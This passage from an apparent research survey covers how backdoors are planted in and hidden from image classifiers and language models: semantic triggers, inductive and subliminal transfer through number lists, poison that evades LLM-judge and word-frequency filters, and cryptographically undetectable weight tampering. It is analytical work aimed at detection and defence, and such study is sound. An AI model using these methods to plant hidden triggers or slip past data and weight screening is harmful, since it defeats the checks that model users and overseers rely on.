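They support the argument with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Every altered picture showed a cat in a hat, correctly labelled, so there was no obvious reason for a detector to flag it. In another example, they used an ordinary ImageNet classifier trained on unaltered data, and adding a tennis ball to a photograph made it answer "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that deer antlers do something similar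 in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in several experiments above.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make the groups overlap. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, which is false for some attacks that keep the correct labels. Defences that divide the data among many models and take a vote assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, but real classifiers also rely on rare ones.

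They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more such example. To estimate it for each attack, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half the dataset. They then removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the examples and trained a new model on the rest.

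The defence worked against all eight attacks tested. In one, which poisoned 1.5% of the images, the trigger cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 20%. After the suspicious images were removed, accuracy was about 85% with or without the trigger. Across the eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images after the defence was between 83% and 85%. In one case with 5% poison, the method initially failed because half of the dataset contained more than enough poison to install the backdoor, so one more example made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this.

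Khaddaj and colleagues also respond to the worry that their method may flag a natural feature. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to worry about it less. This is convincing for security purposes, because an attacker who can fool a classifier with a tennis ball doesn't need to plant anything.

Another reply is that the argument applies to examiners who know nothing about the clean distribution. In Khaddaj and colleagues' hat example, an examiner with a clean dataset for comparison could see that hats had become much more common among the cats. This comparison relies on knowledge of the clean data, so it is consistent with their conclusion that detection requires an assumption of that kind. But it also shows that the obstacle is missing information, which a defender can sometimes obtain.

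A third reply applies to models that do more than classify images. "Cat" is a legitimate answer from an image classifier, but running a stranger's command is unwanted whatever triggered it, so an examiner can judge the response without deciding whether the trigger is natural. This helps less when the hidden response is a slanted opinion that an honest writer might also hold (own inference).

Some evidence suggests that planted and natural features also overlap inside language models. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a trigger that switches the output language. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in handling the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model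 (own calculation from their overlap scores). A detector that looks for machinery used only by the backdoor could therefore miss much of the backdoor.

### Harmless facts that point to a hidden rule

A semantic trigger still has to appear in the poisoned data, next to the response. In late 2025, however, Jan Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which the model learns both the trigger and the response by generalising from examples that contain neither. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told it the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film.

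The same research found that a model can generalise broadly from narrow data. Training GPT-4.1 on outdated names for birds made it behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. A model trained on 90 harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler adopted his persona. A model trained on the same details, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples and a trigger, adopted the persona only when the trigger was present.

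In these cases, the model already knows about the films or the historical figure, so the training data only have to point to that knowledge. A reader who judges each example separately will see a true answer to a harmless question. The pattern appears when the examples are taken together, and an examiner could search for it like any other slice of the data, by counting how many examples fit each well-known person. Searching a million people would raise the threshold to only about 5.3 standard deviations (own calculation).

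*Phantom Transfer* reports tests of filters on two of Betley and colleagues' datasets, the Hitler dataset and one about Israeli dishes. A language model judge, given a description of the attack, removed every example from both, with almost no false alarms. A word-frequency filter tuned on clean data removed all of the Hitler examples but none of the dish examples. Judging examples one at a time can therefore work for someone who already knows the theme, but these results do not show how many examples a judge without the description would have caught.

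### Traits carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, even someone who knows the theme cannot see it in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

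Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed a backdoor from teacher models to student models through lists of numbers. They trained three teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, which the teachers did almost perfectly. Each student then trained on about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that had not appeared in the teachers' training, so the students had partly learned the general rule.

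The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. They learned from both the lists and the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens at each position. A student trained on only the finished lists needed about 3.4 million examples before it gave any French answers to women's names. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and had dropped to 8.5% by the end of training.

A single list gives almost no evidence of which model wrote it, but the evidence adds up over many lists. Suppose each list has a KL divergence of 0.001 from the lists an unaltered model would write. The total variation distance for one list is then at most 0.022, so even the best test is hardly better than guessing. For 90,000 independent lists, the total KL divergence is 90, and the likelihood-ratio test would almost never be wrong (own calculation, with an assumed divergence). That test needs both the teacher and the unaltered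 model. Dubiński and colleagues had both, and used the same ratio to select the half of the lists most typical of the teacher.

An examiner without the teacher could compare how often each number occurs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the hidden signal is in those frequencies. They replaced every number in a set of lists with a random draw that matched the biased teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The new lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. A simple count might reveal the trait in some models but miss most of the signal in others.

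Earlier experiments had found that the order mattered much more. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Tang and colleagues point out that those experiments used instruction-tuned models and somewhat different methods. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a defender cannot rely on shuffling to clean a dataset.

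Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter they trained and disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it when training all the weights of a small model. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different origins, and neither did Dubiński and colleagues when they tried to pass on a skill at counting letters. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between such models. Among their Pythia students that beat every control, the median rise in preference for the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started from the same model, and 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order.

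The trait can also depend on conditions that nobody chose. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with the model's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present. Without it, the rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%, so the instruction had in effect become a trigger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also finds that training sometimes strengthens a related trait more than the teacher's own. Number lists are therefore an unreliable way to install a precise rule.

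An examiner can sometimes identify the hidden trait itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a method that recovers the trait from the full set of the teacher's outputs. The paper also recovers it directly from the change in the student's weights.

### The same effect in ordinary text

*Phantom Transfer* does something similar with ordinary questions and answers. The teacher model was instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers, and filters removed every recognisable reference to the target. Students from other model families still acquired the preference, so this attack does not need the teacher and student to share an origin, whereas attacks using number lists usually do.

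A language model judge given an exact description of the attack flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4%. These rates are about what chance would give, since the basic versions of the judge and the word-frequency filter flagged 7.8% and 3.6% of a clean dataset. Having another model rewrite every answer weakened the attack in most cases but did not stop it. With GPT-4.1 as the student and Ronald Reagan as the target, the success rate dropped from 80% to 60%.

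The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples to tell clean data from four kinds of poison. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Using it to delete examples stopped only one attack in four. But even a classifier this weak could show that a dataset was poisoned. If it gave the correct poison label to 30% of the examples in a poisoned dataset and the same label to 20% of the examples in a clean one, it would assign that label to about 300 of 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, a surplus of nearly eight standard deviations (own calculation).

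The attack also works with a trigger. The researchers hid a liking for Ronald Reagan in the questions and a liking for Catholicism in the answers, and the trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. References to the United States had a similar but weaker effect.

Without a trigger, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The frequency formula predicts this if the condition is so broad that every clean example meets it and counteracts the poisoning (own inference).

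### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean examples that lack the trigger can help a student model learn a hidden behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, asked a teacher model that always answered in German to write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and never on the others.

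Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave a rate of at most 4.0%. The name was essential, because removing it from all the prompts reduced the rate to zero in every setting tested.

They explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, which is a much larger part of each example. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With m poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

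L = 1/[1 + c/m + c/(a + tn)],

where t runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values in the paper (a = 50, c = 1,500) and t = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones (own calculation). The formula does not explain why another model, Gemma, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

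This is compatible with the frequency formula, in which only clean examples that contain the trigger count against the attacker. The clean examples in this experiment contained the task without the trigger, and helped the model separate the two.

The effect also appeared with bird names. Clarke and colleagues made 600 poisoned examples by pairing the outdated bird names with differently worded requests, again with Michael as the trigger. When trained on these alone, one model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples of current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%, although the language model that judged the answers was lenient. Unrelated clean data had no such effect in the bird or number experiments. The researchers have not tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

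The same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set and install a backdoor in another, so a test that scores each example on its own, however good, cannot be right in both cases. A trial run on a suspicious batch of data could also give false reassurance, because the batch may do nothing until someone mixes it with the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of strength avoids this problem in principle, since it tests each example alongside a random part of the whole training set (own inference), but nobody can train 100,000 large language models to calculate it. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies the source, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from different sources. This would take less computation, but they have not tested it.

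## Changes to the weights that no test, or no affordable test, can find

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor in the weights without changing the training data. Honestly trained weights vary from one training run to the next, and tampered weights may fall within that variation. For one type of network, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an examiner who has every weight and unlimited computing time can do little better than guess. For other networks, the guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden is weaker, because a test exists but nobody knows how to run it in feasible time.

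### A first layer with a secret direction

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input, a list of d_in numbers, by a matrix of weights to produce a shorter list of d_out numbers. These weights are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, which means similar lists cannot produce very different outputs and different lists cannot produce very similar ones. The inputs must consist of whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

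Each condition has precedents. For example, engineers use random first layers to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. But most networks in use don't meet all the conditions. Ordinary training adjusts the first layer too. The common ReLU function turns all negative numbers into zero, so it can give different lists the same output. A classifier with ten classes has to compress its data again near the end, which the second condition forbids. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues therefore used a variant, Leaky ReLU, and a network that outputs a long numerical description of an image, called an embedding, instead of a label.

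The backdoor is a secret vector z with d_in entries, each +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer draws a first layer that maps z almost to zero, so adding z to any input barely changes the output. For an image, adding z makes each pixel one step brighter or darker. The demonstration used a scaled-up z, and the altered picture of an ankle boot still had an embedding much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

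This gives the owner less power than the backdoors in earlier sections. The owner can make the network treat two different inputs alike, but cannot choose its answer. That could cause false matches in a system that recognises things by comparing embeddings. It also has a legitimate use: a trainer could prove who made a model by revealing z, which anyone could check with two queries.

The tampering is hard to detect because an honest first layer also maps some vectors almost to zero by chance. There are 2^d_in possible vectors, and the chance that a given vector shrinks every output to a fraction κ of its normal size is roughly κ^d_out. So an honest layer should have at least one such vector if κ is above about 2^(−d_in/d_out).

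Some layers contain more of these vectors than others, and the dishonest procedure favours a layer in exact proportion to how many it contains. If every layer had the same number, the honest and dishonest distributions would be identical. The chi-square divergence (χ²) between them is the variance of that number divided by the square of its mean (own restatement of the paper's formula). Bogdanov and colleagues show that this is small when d_out is much smaller than d_in, which gives

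TV ≲ √(d_out/d_in),

apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. The later layers don't help the examiner, because the honest and dishonest trainers produce them from the first layer in the same way.

To measure what the owner gains, the paper compares the owner's colliding inputs with the best that anyone else can find in feasible time. The ratio of the two distances between outputs is the backdoor's strength. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something nobody else can. It is at least of order

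2^(d_in/d_out)/√(d_in · d_out),

divided by a further factor for how much the later layers distort distances. The table ignores this factor and all constants, so its entries are only orders of magnitude (own calculations).

| d_in | d_out | Limit on TV | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 10^27 |

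The first row has the dimensions of the demonstration, which used 28-by-28-pixel images. At that size the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact TV for particular sizes to future work. The guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses its input heavily.

They also show that the limit on TV is nearly exact, using a test that sums a layer's squared weights and takes almost no computing time. A tampered layer has almost no variation in the direction of z, so its sum is about d_out lower on average than an honest layer's, which has a standard deviation of √(2 · d_in · d_out). With d_in = 10,000 and d_out = 100, the shortfall is 100 and the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to about 0.97. For a layer the size of the demonstration's, they add up to about 0.84 (own calculations).

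The square root law applies here too: the layer has d_in · d_out weights, and the shortfall stays hidden as long as it is much smaller than the square root of that number. Evidence accumulates across networks, as it does across coin tosses. If one trainer tampered with 800 networks of the larger size, the combined shortfall would be about two standard deviations, and the same test would have false-positive and false-negative rates of about 16% each (own calculation).

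### Keeping the vector secret

A small TV alone does not give the owner any advantage. The advantage also depends on the assumption that other people cannot find vectors like z quickly. If they could, everyone would have the same power over every network of this kind.

With d_in = 10,000 and d_out = 100, there should be vectors that shrink every output to about 10^−30 of its normal size. The best known fast algorithm only finds vectors that shrink outputs to about a tenth (own calculations from the paper's formulas). Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can come close to the shrinkage that is possible. This assumption follows from the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points of a lattice is easy in two dimensions, but the time needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of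 dimensions. The connection makes the assumption more credible, because an algorithm that found such vectors in random matrices could also solve the hardest cases of a certain kind of lattice problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

The proof shows that tampering does not make the vector easy to find. A fast algorithm that found it in tampered networks with probability P would also find it in honest ones with probability at least about P², which the assumption rules out unless P is negligible.

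In small experiments, the researchers planted vectors in matrices with d_in = 100 and d_out between 10 and 30, then used three algorithms to look for vectors that did as well. The planted vectors gave outputs of total size around 10^−10, while the smallest outputs the algorithms achieved were between 0.03 and 0.13. A fourth algorithm, designed for lattices, also failed in tests with d_in of up to 50 unless the planted vector was extremely good.

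The theorem's guarantee does not cover these experiments. An untampered matrix of that size contains no vector nearly as good as the planted ones, so anyone who found one would have proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible, but have not proved, that no fast test can distinguish a tampered matrix from an untampered one. The backdoor would then be computationally but not statistically undetectable.

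### A pattern that takes too long to find

Several backdoors of the computational kind rely on a problem called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse problem, an examiner has n samples, each a list of d numbers, and must decide whether the data have been tampered with. In untampered data, all the numbers are independent and have variance 1. In tampered data, the variance is 1 + θ along one secret direction, which involves only k of the d numbers.

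A quick method is to measure the variance of each of the d numbers separately. The secret direction adds only θ/k to each of the k numbers it involves. Among d honest variances, the largest chance excess is about 2√(ln d/n), so the quick method needs

θ > 2k√(ln d/n).

A slow method is to check every combination of k numbers. The right combination shows the whole of θ at once, instead of a k-th of it. There are far more combinations than single numbers, so the largest chance excess is bigger, but only by a factor of about √k. The slow method therefore needs

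θ > 2√(k ln d/n).

The second threshold is lower than the first by a factor of √k (own derivation). For example, take 10,000 samples of a million numbers each, with a secret direction that involves 64 of them. The quick method needs a θ of about 4.8, which is 8 times the 0.6 or so that the slow method needs, but the slow method has to check about 10^295 sets of 64 numbers (own calculations). For values of θ well inside that gap, the data contain enough evidence to determine whether a secret direction is present, but nobody knows how to extract it in feasible time. Better fast methods exist, but when k is well below √d they lower the threshold by no more than a constant factor.

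The belief that no fast method will close the gap comes mainly from the planted clique problem. Suppose 10,000 people attend a conference, and each pair has a 50% chance of knowing each other. The largest group who all know each other will have about 20 people. If someone secretly arranged for 50 people to know each other, the group would stand out, because one that large would almost never arise by chance. Yet known fast methods become reliable only when the group has around √10,000, or 100, members (own example). Researchers have proved that, for suitable sizes, a fast test for sparse PCA would also give a fast test for planted cliques.

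### The first backdoors with a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues used sparse PCA to hide a backdoor in a network with one hidden layer of random neurons. Each neuron's incoming weights are one sample, and the dishonest trainer gives them slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction. This doesn't affect ordinary inputs, but an input shifted in that direction excites the neurons more than usual, which can change the answer. An examiner who could detect the extra variance quickly could also solve sparse PCA quickly.

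Their other white-box construction concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The dishonest trainer chooses waves with a hidden pattern. The proof, like that of Bogdanov and colleagues, relies on lattice problems. In both constructions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, and the examiner may inspect even those.

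A third construction can add a backdoor to any model, but hides it only from examiners who cannot see the weights. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The modified model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. An examiner limited to queries cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. Collecting signed inputs doesn't help the examiner find others, because nobody can use them to sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make the backdoor persist through further training. But someone with the weights could find the machinery that checks signatures.

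These results also limit what a buyer can learn about a model's robustness. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that never changed their answer after a tiny change to the input. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, a tiny change to any input could fool it, yet no efficient examiner could distinguish it from a robust one.

However, an undetectable backdoor does not necessarily give its owner an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn's observation that, in the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the owner's, so the backdoor's strength is below one. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that the tampered model looks like an honestly trained one, but had not analysed what others could do without the key. Their definition of undetectability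 does not require that analysis.

A buyer can prevent the white-box attacks without being able to detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough. The buyer would also need proof that the trainer used these numbers, and such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Checking the network of Bogdanov and colleagues would take much less computation, because training never changes its first layer. The buyer could generate that layer from a public seed and compare it with the delivered one, which would leave the trainer no random variation in which to hide a change (own inference).

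All these attacks require control over the weights or the random numbers behind them, which someone who can only poison labels does not have.

### Hiding a backdoor in a trained classifier

Random first layers make a proof easier because the clean distribution is known exactly. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in an ordinary trained network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) therefore construct their own clean distribution. They add random noise to weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier and use the noisy versions as the honest models.

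The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a weak signal along a secret sparse direction. This signal makes the model assign images containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient examiner who could reliably distinguish this model from the noisy originals could solve sparse PCA in the parameter range where it is thought to be hard. They also show that if the original classifier has a large enough margin, the noise does not change its classifications.

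They tested the attack on three kinds of network, each trained on three datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (house numbers). On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for the deeper ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the nine configurations.

Three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, had an average advantage of 0.12. The advantage is the share of backdoored models a detector flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so the false-alarm and miss rates added up to 0.88 on average. Guessing would give a sum of 1, so the detectors did little better than guessing, though their failure is weak evidence about other detectors. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success in some configurations, but not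 reliably. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them, as Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested.

The loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the noise leaves every answer unchanged, the honest models have exactly the original's accuracy. An examiner who knows that figure could then detect even a drop of 1.5 points by testing a suspect model on 10,000 labelled images, because chance moves the result by only about 0.3 points for a model that is right about 90% of the time. If the noise itself causes the drop, the noisy models are not equivalent to the original. Either way, the theory does not fully describe models of the size tested. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as layers grow without limit (own inference).

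The hardness assumption also needs a small correction. As stated in the paper, it allows the secret direction to involve up to √d numbers and θ to be anything that grows more slowly than k√(ln d/n). At k = √d, simply summing the squared weights is a successful test for some of the permitted values of θ. When θ is c·k/√n, the sum shifts by about 0.7c standard deviations, and c may grow with d. A somewhat sparser direction avoids the problem (own calculation).

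The theoretical gap is also modest at realistic sizes. In a layer with 512 inputs, √d is about 22, and the slow method can detect signals at most 4.7 times weaker than the quick one can. Searching all sets of 22 inputs would still be infeasible, since there are about 10^38 of them (own calculations).

### Is the noisy original the right comparison?

A platform that screens uploaded models needs to know whether a model came from honest training, but the theorem compares the backdoored model with a trained model to which someone has added noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such weights do not occur naturally. If honest developers almost never add this noise, a test for the noise could catch the backdoor even though no fast test can find the secret signal hidden in it.

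Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this by defining a clean model by its behaviour. A model that does its job and has no planted trigger is clean, however strange its weights, so a sound detector should not reject it. A test for noise would therefore be unsound, because it would also flag harmless noisy models.

That standard is reasonable for judging guilt but demanding for a platform. Suppose one honest upload in 1,000 contained noise of this kind. A platform that rejected all models with such noise would turn away 0.1% of honest uploads and catch every backdoor of this type (own example). The theorem shows that two distributions are hard to tell apart, but the real clean distribution, P₀ in the first section, may be neither of them.

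The platform would still need a reliable test for the noise, and nobody has established that one exists. Eggen and colleagues found that the trained weights they studied have a few strong patterns on top of nearly uniform random variation. Added noise might look like more of that variation. An examiner who had the original weights could find the noise by subtracting them, but an attacker who trained the original model would not have to publish its weights.

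The result is therefore strongest against examiners who penalise only backdoors. Extending it to ordinary screening would require evidence about how often honestly trained weights look like the noisy ones.

### Directions the model already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial comparison by using a direction that training has already produced. A network that can distinguish cats from dogs must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal representation leads from one to the other. They strengthen the model's response along a sparse version of that direction, then compute a small change to the input that activates the direction. The method changes only one layer and worked on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with little loss of accuracy. It also survived five defences, including pruning the network and adding noise to its weights, unless the defence made the model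 useless.

They show that detecting the backdoor amounts to choosing between two unknown distributions of weights, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that this is infeasible in practice. But a distribution can be unknown without being hard to compute with. A defender with the training data could train many honest models and learn how they vary. The secret direction is also easier to guess than in sparse PCA, where it is random. With ten classes there are only 45 pairs to connect, so a defender with a few images of each class could compute a direction for every pair. The defender would still have to know how much variation is normal along each direction (own inferences).

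This attack also makes the distinction between planting a backdoor and finding one less clear. Eggen and colleagues argue that every trained classifier contains such directions. An attacker may therefore only need to find one, as with the tennis ball that fooled an unaltered ImageNet classifier.

### Models that nobody can read

A more general construction uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how it works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers obfuscate every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient examiner can tell their obfuscated versions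 apart.

Under this assumption, an attacker can backdoor a model trained by any method, and no efficient examiner can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights. As with digital signatures, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. In the main construction, the trigger sits in the least significant digits of a numerical input. Words have no such digits, so the version for language models uses steganography to hide the trigger in text.

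Kalavasis and colleagues describe the constructions as purely theoretical. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. The honest model also has to be obfuscated, because otherwise the obfuscation would reveal which model is backdoored. A buyer who can insist on a readable model therefore avoids this attack, although the weights of ordinary networks are also hard to read (own inference).

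### How firm the assumptions are

All the computational results depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic system and were not expected to. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that one of its Claude models had found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

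The attack targets structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. The best practical attacks had essentially ignored these regularities, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). The new attack exploits them, but it needs a quantum computer and has an advantage only on structures far larger than those in use. For the smallest versions of the current standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards but urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is improving the tools of analysis so quickly.

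The matrices in the backdoor constructions lack this algebraic structure. Their entries are independent random numbers, and the proofs concern general lattices. CIRG states that Anthropic found no faster attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattice systems, and that some of the new results strengthen the theoretical foundations of these systems. The November papers therefore mildly support the view that these backdoors are hard to detect. The table shows what each construction requires; the last column is this report's own assessment.

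| Construction | What must be hard | Effect of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Problems on unstructured lattices | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Problems on unstructured lattices | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random neurons | Sparse PCA, supported by planted clique | None |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA, supported by planted clique | None |
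| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Forging a digital signature | Relevant only if the signature scheme uses structured lattices |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Inverting one-way functions and seeing through obfuscation | None reported |

Planted clique has had less security scrutiny than lattice problems. Researchers have studied it for decades, but internet security does not depend on it, and CIRG's assessment covers only lattices. It is also easier than the problems cryptographers normally rely on. An examiner can solve it by checking all groups slightly larger than chance would produce, which takes about n^(log n) steps for n people. That grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With 10,000 people, the examiner would still have to check about 10^80 groups of 27 (own calculation).

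Another widely held assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, a basic puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a proof that a computer can check. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

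None of the backdoor proofs uses that hypothesis. Most assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and a method slightly faster than exponential is still far slower than polynomial. The exception is a version of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem in which the first layer compresses the input to a single number. It assumes that even some algorithms much slower than polynomial cannot solve lattice problems. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation. These would threaten even this version only if someone extended them to unstructured lattices and made them much faster (own inference).

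If one of the assumptions failed, the consequences would depend on the construction. A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would let examiners detect the backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues, and those in networks of random neurons. A fast algorithm for unstructured lattices would not make the tampering of Bogdanov and colleagues any easier to detect, because their limit on total variation distance requires no assumption about computing power. But it could let anyone find vectors as good as the owner's, whether or not the network had been tampered with.

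## What poisoned labels can install and what a defender can relearn

The backdoors in the previous section need an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. An attacker who can only poison the data must rely on ordinary training to learn the trigger rule from examples. Kaneko proved that this limits what such an attacker can hide. If training can learn a rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. A rule that nobody can feasibly learn would be safe from the defender, but the attacker could not install it by poisoning the data.

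Defenders want the rule itself because blocking known triggers one at a time fails when the attacker can keep making new ones. If the trigger is a writing style, for example, the attacker can produce any number of texts that have it. The worst case would be a rule as hard to copy as the digital signatures in the previous section. Kaneko asks whether poisoned data can install such a rule.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

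Let V(x) be 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko counts V as installed if the model fails to give the hidden response to only a small share ε₁ of the inputs with the trigger and gives it to only a small share ε₀ of the others. Both shares matter because a model that gave the hidden response to every input would have a perfect attack success rate without having learned any rule.

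The theorem covers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels. In a language model, the label is the response in the training example: the hidden response if V(x) = 1 and an ordinary response if V(x) = 0. The attacker may choose the kinds of input and run the training. But the network's design, settings, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as those later used to test whether the backdoor works.

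Now suppose someone has a set of labelled examples and wants to learn V. They can train a model on the examples exactly as the attacker would, then classify any new input by checking whether the model gives the hidden response. This is a learning algorithm for V, and its error rate is

ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0).

If 10% of inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor fails to activate on 5% of those and activates on 2% of the rest, the classifier is wrong on 2.3% of all inputs (own example).

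Kaneko assumes that everything about the training is public except V, just as cryptographers usually assume that everything about a cipher is public except the key. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the training and expect a classifier about as accurate as the backdoor. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, because the poisoned training would itself be an efficient algorithm that learns the rule.

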